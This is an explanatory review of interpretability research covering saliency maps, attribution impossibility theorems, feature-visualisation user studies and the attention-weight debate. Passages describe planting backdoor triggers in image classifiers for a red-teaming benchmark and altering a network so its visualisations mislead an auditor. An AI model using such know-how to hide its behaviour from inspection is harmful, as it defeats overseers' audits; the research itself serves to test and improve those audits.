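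In those tests the researchers knew where to look, but a hospital engineer checking a classifier usually doesn't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in the training pictures of one category. They then added the same cue to pictures that the network had placed in other categories, and counted the network as relying on the cue if more than 85% of those pictures moved into the planted category. In the normal networks they used for comparison, fewer than 10% moved.

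The table gives the SSIM between the saliency map and an ideal map that highlights only the tag. All the pictures contain the tag, but only one of the two networks uses it.

| Pictures | Method | Network relies on the tag | Network ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Hand X-rays | Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Knee X-rays | Plain gradient | 0.51 | 0.42 |
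| Knee X-rays | Guided backpropagation | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Dogs | Plain gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Dogs | Guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlight the tag when the network uses it (left column), but they also highlight it when the network ignores it (right column). For dogs, the plain gradient matched the tag better when the network ignored it. An engineer who saw the tag highlighted could therefore easily conclude, wrongly, that the network relied on it. Guided backpropagation scores highest in most rows, although it did very badly in the randomisation tests. It tends to redraw sharp shapes such as the tag, which would help it in both columns.

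None of the methods reliably revealed the blur, which has no obvious outline to highlight. And if the engineer doesn't suspect a tag and examines only X-rays without one, the maps have no tag to highlight. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way of scoring explanations and offers more hope that some of them can expose unknown cues. The X-ray results concern artificial marks, so they don't show whether saliency maps pick out the signs of disease that a radiologist would look for.

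Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, used a more conspicuous cue. They trained a classifier to give a wrong answer whenever a certain patch appeared in a photograph. A smiley face, for example, made it answer "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time. The patch covered 64 by 64 pixels of a 224 by 224 picture, so a correct saliency map would highlight a square whose position was known. They ran 16 saliency methods on two networks, using 100 pictures containing such patches, and correlated each map with the square.

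Only one method consistently beat an edge detector. It was occlusion, which works much like the sliding grey square that Zeiler and Fergus used in 2013. Plain gradients, LIME and a few others were better than the edge detector on average, but not by much. The scoring is rather strict, because a network might recognise the smiley face by its mouth alone, and a map that highlighted only the mouth would be correct and still lose marks. The task also suits occlusion, and Casper and colleagues warn that it has trouble with very small features, very large ones and combinations of several. They add that a user who already has pictures containing the patch could simply look at which ones the network gets wrong. (Most of their paper tests methods that synthesise images of the trigger without needing such pictures.)

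### Whether the maps help people

A person may still be able to spot the problem from a map that scores 0.7 against an ideal one. In an experiment in the 2020 study by Adebayo and colleagues, 54 people played quality testers at a company selling dog-breed classifiers. They saw photographs, the network's predictions and saliency maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the network for sale.

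For a sound network, the median ratings were 4 with plain gradients, 4 with SmoothGrad and 3 with Integrated Gradients. For a network that relied on backgrounds, they were 2, 2 and 3, in the same order. Most participants noticed that these maps highlighted the wrong part of the picture, yet some recommended the network anyway. Participants rejected networks trained on wrong labels more firmly, with medians of 1, 2 and 1, but the reasons they gave were overwhelmingly the wrong predictions rather than the maps. People can often recognize a wrong dog breed without a map, and Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that users might rely more on the maps in a field they know nothing about.

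The 2022 study was larger, with 200 participants, and had a control group who saw only the predictions. Some participants were warned about possible false cues and the others were not. These are the median ratings for a network that relied on a planted cue:

| What participants saw | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 |
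| Scores for named concepts (TCAV) | 3 | 2 |

TCAV measures how strongly a network's answer depends on a concept the user chooses, such as "hospital tag". Only people who saw its scores and had been warned rejected the network. The saliency maps may have made people somewhat more doubtful, since those who saw them gave a median rating one point below the control group's. But that median was 3, which is too neutral to count as a clear rejection.

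### What a complete and linear score cannot reveal

A better method might have done better in these experiments. But Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a large class of methods offers no guarantee for one common use of attributions, predicting how a model's output would change if one feature changed. A rejected loan applicant, for example, might want to know whether a higher income would help, and a doctor might want to know whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis.

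The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its output on the reference input (for SHAP, its average output over many reference inputs). A method is linear if, when a model adds up a separate function of each feature, the method gives each feature the score it would get if that feature's function were the whole model.

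A model with one input is enough to show the problem. Let the reference be 0 and the applicant's value be 10, and compare three models:

- **Model 1** outputs z/2. It gives 0 at the reference and 5 for the applicant.
- **Model 2** outputs z up to 7.5, and 15 − z after that. It also gives 0 and 5.
- **Model 3** outputs the distance between z and 5. It gives 5 and 5.

With only one input, completeness determines the score, which is 5 for the first two models and 0 for the third. If the applicant's value rises to 11, Model 1's output rises to 5.5 and Model 2's falls to 4, although their scores were identical. Model 3's output rises from 5 to 6, although its score was 0. So a positive score doesn't mean that increasing the feature will increase the output, and a score of zero doesn't mean that the feature has no effect.

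Linearity extends the argument to a model with many features, because it lets the proof treat one feature at a time. The theorem also assumes that at least some of the reference values lie outside the range of changes the user is asking about, and that the models are flexible enough to bend in between, as Model 2 does at 7.5. ReLU networks are flexible enough.

Bilodeau and colleagues state the conclusion in the language of medical tests. Suppose a user looks at the scores and decides between two descriptions of the model's local behaviour, such as "rising" and "falling". Specificity is the chance of correctly accepting the first when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance of correctly rejecting it when the second is true, each for the least favourable model. Then

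specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so a user who has only the scores is not guaranteed to do better than chance.

This is a worst-case result, and the scores might be more reliable for trained networks than for Model 2. To address this, Bilodeau and colleagues first studied a very simple family of models, axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random from a bell curve. For a certain range of references, the score at x = 1 has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images, and compared the scores with what happened when they varied a feature. Integrated Gradients and SHAP did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method did well on the images. The image results are less relevant to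 ordinary uses of saliency maps, because each feature was a single pixel and few users want to know what happens when one pixel changes.

The theorem does not show that the scores are wrong. In Models 1 and 2, a score of 5 correctly measures how far the output is from its value at the reference. But people sometimes mistake such scores for predictions about small changes. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on survival.

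The local question can still be answered in several ways. The plain gradient is reliable if the change is small enough, and all the methods are right about linear models. The surest way is to change the feature and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to test whether changing ten watermark pixels by 5% changes the output by 1%. The test would detect an effect more than 90% of the time with no false alarms, provided that the output never changes faster than the pixels do. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so this won't work for a whole photograph.

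Sarpong and Commey overstate the theorem when they describe it as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) comes closer to that description. It gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are strongly correlated. Roughly, if two features carry the same information, equally good models may rely on either one. A ranking that stays the same across these models will be wrong about some of them, unless it leaves the two features unordered.

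### Saliency in 2025 and 2026

Despite this, saliency methods are still among the most common ways of explaining neural networks in genomics, where researchers train networks on DNA sequences and hope to learn biology from them. In *Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, Zhou, Huang and Li (2026) surveyed 3,575 papers from 2010 to 2025 that used interpretability methods of any kind on genomic data. A language model extracted the details from each paper, and its answers agreed with human ones 98% of the time in a check of 100 papers.

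In 86% of the papers, the researchers used a single explanation method. In nearly half, they relied on looking at the results to judge whether they made sense. They tested an explanation with a laboratory experiment in only 2.81% of the papers, or about 100. Most described one to three cases in which the explanation matched known biology, and typically didn't mention whether there had been failures.

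Zhou and colleagues ran five explanation methods, including DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients and LIME, on three recent DNA models that predicted where five transcription factors, proteins that switch genes on and off, attach to DNA. The explanations agreed poorly. The average rank correlation between two methods was at most 0.373, and even the closest pair shared only about 13 of their 20 top-ranked positions. Sarpong and Commey cite a similar result from outside genomics, a median correlation below 0.5 among six methods on four tasks. A researcher who relies on one method might therefore well get a conflicting result from another.

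Zhou and colleagues also compared the explanations with true attachment sites that biologists had already located by experiment. For CTCF, a protein with a long and distinctive site, the typical overlap was above one half for every method. For MAX and GATA1, it was mostly between 0.2 and 0.4. For SP1 and TBP, it was close to zero, but a few sequences still gave a convincing match, so a paper that showed only those could have made the explanations look accurate.

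The poor overlap, which Zhou and colleagues treat as a failure of the explanations, could also be a failure of the models. SP1 attaches to stretches of DNA rich in the letters G and C, and a model can predict a good deal by measuring how common those letters are, without recognising the site. A faithful explanation of such a model would miss the site too. Deletion tests did not settle the matter, because for SP1 and TBP the models' confidence barely fell whichever method chose the positions to mask. This would happen if the models counted letters over a long stretch, but also if all five methods picked the wrong positions. Adebayo and colleagues could check what their network had learned from the birds and the bamboo by showing it a background with no animal. A similar check here would give the models DNA with the right mix of letters but no attachment site.

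## Feature visualisation: from striking images to controlled tests, 2009 to 2026

Feature visualisation is meant to describe a unit in general, whereas saliency maps explain a network's response to one picture at a time. A program synthesises an image that makes the unit respond as strongly as possible, and a person looks at the image to work out what the unit detects. Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert popularised the technique in their 2017 article *Feature Visualization*, calling it one of "the most promising and developed research directions" for making networks interpretable. Nobody had yet measured whether the images helped people predict what a unit would do.

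### Climbing towards a stronger response

The underlying technique, activation maximisation, dates from a 2009 report by Dumitru Erhan and colleagues at the University of Montreal. It uses the same kind of gradient as a saliency map. Instead of displaying the gradient, the program adds a little of it to the picture and repeats. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives the rule for each step:

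x ← x + η × ∂a(x)/∂x

where x is the picture, a(x) is the unit's activation and η sets the size of the step.

Unit A in the two-pixel network computes max(0, left − right). If the program starts from a random picture with brightnesses 0.5 and 0.4, A is 0.1. The gradients are 1 and −1, so with η = 0.1 the first step changes the brightnesses to 0.6 and 0.3, which raises A to 0.3. After five steps the left pixel is at 1, the right pixel is at 0, and A is at its maximum. But if the program starts from 0.4 and 0.5, A is 0, both gradients are 0, and the picture never changes. In general, this procedure finds a picture that no small change can improve, which may not be the best picture overall.

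In a large network the result usually looks like coloured static. *Probing the Probes* (2025) compares these fine patterns to those in adversarial examples, which are pictures altered slightly to mislead a network. Researchers have to add constraints to get a recognisable image.

### Whose picture is it?

The simplest constraint is a penalty R(x) that is large for unnatural pictures. The program then looks for the picture that maximises

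a(x) − λR(x)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose R is the squared difference between the two pixels, which favours smooth pictures. For unit A, the best difference in brightness is then 1/(2λ). With λ = 1 the left pixel is brighter by 0.5, a clear contrast. With λ = 5 the difference is only 0.1, and the picture is almost an even grey. The unit is the same in both cases, so the contrast in the picture depends on a number the researcher chose.

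Researchers have tried many constraints. In the 2013 paper that introduced gradient saliency maps, Simonyan and colleagues also synthesised pictures for whole categories, penalising large pixel values. Others penalised differences between neighbouring pixels or blurred the picture at every step. Both techniques remove static, but Fel, Boissin and colleagues point out in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) that they also remove real fine detail such as edges.

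In 2015 Mordvintsev, Olah and Mike Tyka published *Inceptionism*, the work behind Google's DeepDream program, which became famous for filling ordinary photographs with animals and eyes. Their method shifts, rotates or rescales the picture slightly during gradient ascent, so that only patterns that survive these changes build up. In 2017 Olah and colleagues also used such transformations, but represented the picture as a sum of waves, from coarse to fine. Their program adjusts these waves instead of the pixels and amplifies the coarse ones. According to Fel and colleagues, the program needed at least a dozen transformations to work on classifiers like VGG.

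The most lifelike pictures come from learned image generators, which researchers began to use around 2016. The generator is a second network, trained on photographs, and the program searches only among pictures it can produce. If the result is a bird with a perfect beak, the beak may reflect what the unit responds to or what the generator learned from photographs of birds. Fel and colleagues avoid generators for this reason, as do Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) in *VITAL*.

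Milder constraints also weaken the response, as Fel and colleagues measured on FlexiViT, a recent image classifier. Pictures made with the 2017 method produced an average response of 3.22 in the unit for the intended category, compared with 12.4 without the random transformations. The recognisable pictures therefore produce a response far below the unit's maximum. The static that excites the unit most isn't necessarily a better explanation, because the network never receives such images in use.

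Even a perfect, unconstrained search for the image that most activates a unit can mislead. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, retell Ferenc Huszár's example of a unit that responds to random static. Each pixel in the static varies around mid-grey, its most likely value. A unit that responds more strongly to more likely images would therefore respond most to a plain grey square, which looks nothing like static.

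### Can people predict what a unit will do?

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) reported the first controlled test on units inside a network. The test used GoogLeNet (Inception V1), an image classifier from 2014, and visualisations made with the 2017 method. Participants saw nine reference images that excite a unit strongly and nine that excite it very little, then chose which of two new photographs would excite it more. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

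In the first experiment, with ten participants, accuracy was 82% with synthetic reference images and 92% with natural ones, which were the ImageNet photographs that activated the unit most and least. Without reference images, accuracy was close to chance. Participants also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with the photographs and were more often certain of their correct answers. Borowski and colleagues had included the photographs as a baseline and were surprised that participants did better with them.

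A second experiment, with 23 participants, confirmed the result and varied how the images were presented. With the full set of 18 reference images, accuracy was 72% for synthetic images and 91% for natural ones. With a single image that strongly activated the unit, it was 64% and 73%. Experts on such networks did no better than lay people. In the first experiment, units hand-picked as easy to interpret were only slightly, and not significantly, easier than random ones. This partly addresses the suspicion that published visualisations show units that are unusually easy to interpret.

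One could object that photographs have an unfair advantage as guides to other photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that this is the right test because people want to know how a network handles natural pictures. The reply is fair, but supporters of synthetic images also claim that these images can isolate what excites a unit. In photographs, dogs' eyes nearly always appear with dogs' faces, so the photographs that excite a unit most can't show which of the two it responds to.

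Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this claim with an intervention. They took a photograph that strongly activated a GoogLeNet unit and made two copies, covering part of each with a square of uniform colour. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the unit more. For example, someone who knows that a unit responds to eyes should choose the copy in which the eyes are visible.

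The researchers recruited 323 online workers and analysed the answers of 50 in each of five groups. Accuracy was 60% with no reference images, 67% with synthetic ones, and 66% to 67% with natural images, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important patch. All four kinds of reference image helped a little, and none was significantly better than another. A rule that ignores the unit and chooses the copy whose square hides the less varied part of the photograph scored 63%.

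The two lead researchers took the test and did only 1 to 6 percentage points better than the online workers, so carelessness doesn't explain the low scores. The blurred photographs showed participants exactly where the relevant patch was in nine other pictures, yet didn't raise accuracy, which suggests that the low scores were partly due to the task itself. The experiment therefore doesn't support the claim that synthetic images reveal causes better than photographs do, but it is not very sensitive to differences between good explanations.

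### Larger models and harder questions

Larger networks might be easier to interpret, since they have more units and could devote one to each property. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* by repeating the earlier choice between two photographs for nine networks. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and their training sets ranged from about one million pictures to 400 million. More than 1,900 online workers took part, and 30 people saw each of the 767 units.

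With photographs as reference images, accuracy was about 80% for every network. Few of the differences between networks were significant, and the newest designs did slightly worse than GoogLeNet. The researchers made no synthetic images for the two vision transformers, a newer kind of network, because there was no generally accepted way to do so. For the other networks, synthetic images were less helpful than photographs. They worked better for a network trained to resist misleading pictures than for an ordinary network of the same design, which fits the idea that this resistance removes some of the static. But photographs were far more helpful even for that network.

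In the main experiment, one of the two new photographs was among those in ImageNet that activated the unit most, and the other was among those that activated it least. The most worrying result came when the researchers also used slightly less extreme photographs, around the 99th percentile of activation, for two networks. Accuracy fell sharply with natural reference images and came close to chance with synthetic ones. Activations tapered off smoothly, with no sign that the less extreme photographs activated the unit for a different reason. People could therefore recognise the photographs that activated a unit most without understanding how it would respond to other strong examples.

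Some of the earlier success may not have come from understanding the unit. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, ran a null control on two of the nine networks. They replaced the strongly exciting photographs with ones from the middle of the ranking (number 25,000 out of 50,000), which carry almost no information about the unit. Participants should then have done no better than chance, but they were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 (62 people) and 53.6% for ViT-B/32 (46 people).

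Participants could still see the weakly exciting photographs, and used them to rule out an answer. For example, if these photographs contain corn, the unit is probably not a corn detector, so a new photograph of corn is probably the wrong choice. This shortcut helped more with ResNet-50 than with ViT-B/32. ResNet-50 had scored higher in the 2023 study, 83% against 80%, but ViT-B/32 does better when each model is measured from its own baseline.

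This problem affects the comparison between synthetic and natural images less. In Borowski and colleagues' second experiment, some participants saw only strongly exciting images, which removes the shortcut, and photographs still gave higher accuracy than synthetic images.

Colin and colleagues then designed two tasks that participants can't solve by ruling out wrong options. In the first, participants click on the part of a new photograph where they think a feature is active. In the second, they describe the feature in a few words. Each feature is a direction found by a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions. The researchers used these directions instead of single units to try to avoid units that respond to several unrelated things. They analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people on six networks. In the table, a clicking score of 50 is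 chance, and confidence runs from 1 to 5.

| Network | How it was trained | Clicking score | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence in descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | On labelled pictures | 86 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S (smaller) | On labelled pictures | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | On pictures with captions | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | On pictures alone | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
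| SigLIP | On pictures with captions | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | On pictures alone | 71 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

The four general-purpose networks at the bottom all did worse than ViT-B, which is similar in size. Other researchers had held up one of them, DINOv2, as a good example of an interpretable network. Participants were most confident about its features, but they were worst at locating them and agreed least about what they were.

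Colin and colleagues found that networks whose features are active in small, well-defined regions tend to score higher. Zimmermann and colleagues had looked for a similar pattern among individual units in 2023 and found none. The newer result rests on only six networks, so it could easily change with more. The clicking scores also depend on a saliency method, RISE, to decide where a feature is active, though rescoring the clicks with a second method broadly preserved the order of the networks. Participants always saw a synthetic image alongside natural photographs and heat maps, so the study does not show how much the synthetic image contributed.

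### Visualisations that do not match behaviour

Experiments with people can't distinguish a bad picture from a good one that the viewer misreads. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) examined the pictures without relying on viewers. They call a visualisation method unreliable if somebody can change a unit's picture without changing how the unit behaves on the relevant data.

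By that definition, activation maximisation is unreliable. Geirhos and colleagues altered a trained GoogLeNet so that the visualisations of its output units showed whatever they chose, including the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In ResNet-50, they made the visualisations of all 512 units in one layer look nearly identical, with no change in accuracy. This is possible because synthetic images differ so much from photographs that a network can respond to the two in unrelated ways.

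A developer could use this to deceive an auditor who relies on visualisations, though Geirhos and colleagues admit that this may rarely be a realistic threat. They did the demonstration mainly to ask whether ordinary networks also process the two kinds of image differently.

To find out, they took GoogLeNet's output units, where the correct answer is known because each unit stands for one category. For every layer, they measured how similar the activations were for three kinds of pair: two photographs of the same category (such as two cats), two photographs of different categories (such as a cat and an aeroplane), and a photograph and the visualisation of its category. They then rescaled the results so that photographs of the same category score 1 and photographs of different categories score 0.

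Suppose that in some layer the correlation is 0.50 between photographs of two cats, 0.20 between photographs of a cat and an aeroplane, and 0.23 between a photograph of a cat and the "cat" visualisation. The visualisation then scores (0.23 − 0.20) ÷ (0.50 − 0.20) = 0.1. In the real network, the scores stayed near 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, which means that a visualisation was about as similar to photographs of its own class as photographs of other classes were. The scores rose only in the last third.

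The rise at the end is to be expected, since the program built each picture to excite a unit in the last layer. The low scores in earlier layers are more informative, but they don't necessarily show a fault in the method. Photographs of one category share backgrounds and lighting that don't affect the unit, and a visualisation that showed only what excites the unit would leave these out. Geirhos and colleagues accept that low-level details may differ, but argue that a good picture of a cat should at least activate the middle layers in the way that paws and ears do. Their check covers one visualisation method and the output units of one network, but it undermines the assumption that the network processes such a picture through the same steps it uses to recognise a cat.

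### What a maximum cannot reveal

A better search or constraint might produce pictures that pass this check, so Geirhos and colleagues also asked what a perfect visualisation could guarantee. They suppose that a person knows exactly which inputs give the unit its lowest and highest values, and what those values are. The person then has to predict the unit's response f(x) to some other input.

Always guessing halfway between the two values guarantees an error of at most

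(f_max − f_min) ÷ 2

The theorem is that no rule for reading the visualisation can guarantee a smaller error. For every unit and every rule, there is another unit with the same visualisation on which the rule's largest error is at least this big. The result holds for neural networks in general, for trained ones, and even for functions that only rise as their inputs rise.

Three units with a single input between 0 and 1 show why. The first rises steadily from 0 to 1. The second rises slowly to 0.01 as its input goes from 0 to 0.99, then rises steeply to 1. The third rises steeply to 0.99 as its input goes from 0 to 0.01, then rises slowly to 1. All three have their minimum at 0 and their maximum at 1, so they have the same visualisation. At an input of 0.5, however, their responses are 0.5, about 0.005 and about 0.995.

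A second theorem shows that the visualisation can't guarantee the answer to an easier question either, whether a response is closer to the maximum or to the minimum. This is true even for a weighted sum of two inputs. Both (3x₁ + x₂)/4 and (x₁ + 3x₂)/4 are lowest when both inputs are 0 and highest when both are 1, but when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, the first gives 0.75 and the second 0.25. Guarantees are possible only under strong assumptions, for instance that the function is a straight line with one input. If the person knows that the function changes very slowly, the visualisation can at least answer the easier question.

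Like the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, this is a worst-case result. Real units may be much easier to predict than the second and third examples, and people in Borowski and colleagues' experiment predicted responses well above chance. But they were choosing between extremes, where knowing the maximum helps most. When Zimmermann and colleagues tested slightly less extreme cases in 2023, performance fell, as the theorem suggests it might.

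The argument also applies to the natural photographs that activate a unit most strongly, and to interpreting a language model's unit from the texts that activate it most. Photographs do well in the experiments because they resemble the pictures people have to judge, and because nine of them show more about a unit than the one input that activates it most. But they don't guarantee a correct interpretation either, and Geirhos and colleagues note that other researchers have manipulated natural examples too.

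### Making the pictures more natural

Fel and colleagues wanted pictures that people could read on newer and deeper networks, where the 2017 method produced mostly fine, repetitive patterns. Their method, called MACO, uses the fact that each wave in a picture has a strength and an alignment. People recognise objects mainly by the alignments. MACO fixes the strengths at their average over ImageNet photographs and searches only over the alignments:

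x = F⁻¹(r · e^(iφ))

where r stands for the fixed strengths, φ for the alignments, and F⁻¹ turns the waves back into a picture. This keeps fine static from taking over, and the method needs only two transformations, random cropping and added noise.

Fel and colleagues tested MACO on 174 people with the covered-square task, using output units from VGG16, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. Participants who saw MACO's pictures were correct significantly more often than those who saw pictures from the 2017 method. The 2017 method's pictures gave no significant advantage over no pictures. The study had no group that saw natural photographs, so it doesn't show whether MACO's pictures would help more than photographs, which had outperformed the 2017 method's pictures.

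Other classifiers also recognised MACO's pictures more often. When the pictures were made from one version of ResNet, six other networks assigned them to the intended category 82% to 97% of the time, compared with 20% to 64% for the older method. This shows that the pictures contain features many networks share. However, a researcher may be looking for a quirk of one network, which other classifiers wouldn't recognise. Fel and colleagues acknowledge this problem. If a network relies on a spurious pattern that is rare in photographs, a faithful picture may have to look unnatural, and it would score worse on their measures.

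VITAL goes further and abandons maximisation. Görgün and colleagues collect real pictures that strongly activate the unit, then synthesise an image whose activations in earlier layers have the same distribution as those of the real pictures. For units inside the network, they also weight these activations by layer-wise relevance propagation, one of the saliency methods described earlier, to leave out irrelevant features such as the grass behind an animal. As an independent check, CLIP classified 66.6% of VITAL's pictures of ResNet-50 categories correctly, compared with 12.9% of MACO's and 69.1% of real photographs. In a study with 58 people, VITAL's pictures also got higher ratings, and participants' descriptions of them were closer to the true category.

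These results show that VITAL's pictures are easier to recognise. But the method copies its statistics from real photographs, so some of the resemblance is built in. If those photographs are already available, the user could look at them instead, and the ratings don't show what the synthetic pictures add. VITAL might also do well on Geirhos and colleagues' check, because the method matches activations in earlier layers, which is close to what the check measures. Passing would then be weak evidence, as it is for saliency maps designed to pass the randomisation test.

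Some recent methods have returned to image generators, adjusting the text prompt until the resulting picture excites the unit. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) argues that this works fairly well for output units, since a prompt can usually name the category, but that a unit inside the network may respond to something no prompt describes, so much of the information is lost. The paper proposes a method, EnergyDPS, to avoid this loss.

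### Finding what the photographs lack

If a network has learned to react to something missing from a dataset of natural photographs, the photographs that produce the strongest reactions will not reveal it, but a synthetic image might.

Casper and colleagues built their benchmark around this possibility. The smiley face described earlier was one of 12 triggers they planted, each of which makes a classifier give a particular wrong answer. Four were patches, four were styles, such as a photograph redrawn with the texture of elephant skin or wood grain, and four were everyday objects, such as a fork or a doughnut. The patches and styles worked 82% to 100% of the time, and the objects 31% to 43%. Methods had no access to photographs containing a trigger and had to produce pictures from which a person could identify it.

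Casper and colleagues compared seven existing methods, including the 2017 form of feature visualisation applied both to the unit for the wrong answer and to inner units that contribute to it. On average, the best method adjusts an image generator until it produces a patch that misleads the classifier in many different photographs. They then developed two variants of this method, one that trains the generator to produce a range of such patches and another that searches for misleading combinations of natural pictures. They concluded that synthesis methods achieved more than saliency maps while using less information, but still had much room for improvement.

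The winning method relies on a learned generator, which Fel and colleagues avoid because it can supply details of its own. That objection matters less in this benchmark, because the true trigger is known and researchers can check whether people identify it from the picture. It matters more when the fault is unknown. Casper and colleagues warn that a synthetic picture may affect the network through a hidden pattern instead of the features a person sees in it, and that only further tests can show which.

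The most common defence of feature visualisation is that it suggests hypotheses for other methods to test. Olah and colleagues themselves wrote that "by itself, feature visualization will never give a completely satisfactory understanding". Leavitt and Morcos criticise how researchers use such pictures, but agree that the pictures can suggest ideas, provided the ideas are specific enough to be proved wrong. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using them for exploration but not for confirmation, and always together with natural examples.

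Testing such an idea can be quick. The best picture for unit A might suggest that the unit detects a bright left pixel, but one picture with both pixels bright is enough to refute this. The visualisation was still useful, even though the first idea it suggested was wrong.

The defence is reasonable, but the method should still be compared with sources of ideas that take less work. For units that respond to ordinary things, the photographs that activate them most strongly are easier to obtain than synthetic images and have done at least as well in every direct comparison described here. The case for synthetic images is stronger where the photographs may lack the relevant feature.

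Researchers often use both optimised images and natural examples. *SALVE* (2025) applies activation maximisation to features found by a sparse autoencoder, still using random transformations and penalties on large pixel values and on differences between neighbouring pixels. *Probing the Probes* uses the 2017 transformations to visualise directions in a network's activations that represent concepts such as "car" or "horse", and finds the results consistent with natural examples for the same directions. This consistency is some evidence that the images are not artefacts of the optimisation. But both kinds of picture show only what activates a direction most, so even when they match, they may not show much about how it responds to an average photograph.

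## Attention weights, probes and activation patching in language models, 2018 to 2025

Most of the networks discussed so far classify pictures, but researchers who study language models have relied more on attention weights, probes and activation patching. Each method became widely accepted, and a control experiment then cast serious doubt on it. Their defenders gave better replies than most defenders of other methods did, and some of the disputes are still open.

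### Weights that look like a ranking of words

Many language models compute an attention weight for each word, so researchers can obtain a map without a separate procedure. In the models that started the debate, an encoder processes a text and produces a list of numbers for each word, called the word's hidden state. The network scores each state and uses the softmax formula to convert the scores into weights that add up to 1. It then averages the hidden states using these weights and bases its prediction on the average. For example, scores of 2, 0 and 0 give weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The first word's hidden state gets most of the weight, but the first word does not necessarily account for most of the prediction.

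Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if attention weights explain a model's prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing them should change the prediction. They mainly studied BiLSTMs, networks that read a text in both directions, so that each word's hidden state can contain information about all the others.

Attention weights correlated weakly with gradients (average rank correlation 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the dataset and category) and with the effect of deleting each word in turn (0.05 to 0.44). Gradients and deletion mostly agreed better with each other than either did with attention. Jain and Wallace don't treat gradients or deletion as ground truth, and the history of gradient maps gives good reason not to.

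For the second test, they shuffled the attention weights among the words of a text 100 times, kept everything else fixed, and recorded the typical change in the model's output. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing a classifier's output by no more than 0.01. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste". An alternative set highlighted "was", yet the output stayed at 0.01, which is a firm "negative". Shuffling the weights for this review typically changed the output by only 0.006.

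For example, suppose a review has three words, and their hidden states would contribute −2.0, −1.9 and −2.1 to the score for "positive". These numbers are similar because each state already reflects the whole review. Weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give a score of −2.00, and moving the large weight to the last word changes it only to −2.07. If each state reflected only its own word, the contributions might be −3, 0 and 1, and the same move would change the score from −2.3 to 0.5.

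Jain and Wallace suspected this kind of mixing, and their results with an encoder that processes each word separately support the idea. The average correlation between attention and gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. There were also exceptions among the BiLSTMs. When a model predicted from a hospital discharge summary that a patient had diabetes, changing the attention weights usually did change the prediction, probably because a few words strongly indicated the diagnosis.

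### "Attention is not not Explanation"

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but not the experiments with alternative weights. A trained part of the network computes the weights, and Jain and Wallace had replaced its output separately for each text, with no guarantee that any trained network would produce such weights. An average film review in the data has 179 words, so the search could adjust 179 weights while keeping a single output steady. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that finding a second explanation does not make the first one false.

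In "Attention is not not Explanation" (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter first tested a baseline that gives every word the same weight. On two collections of news articles, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934. The network barely needs attention for those tasks, so showing that the weights can be rearranged without changing its predictions proves little. Detecting diabetes from hospital discharge summaries is a better test, because the score there fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

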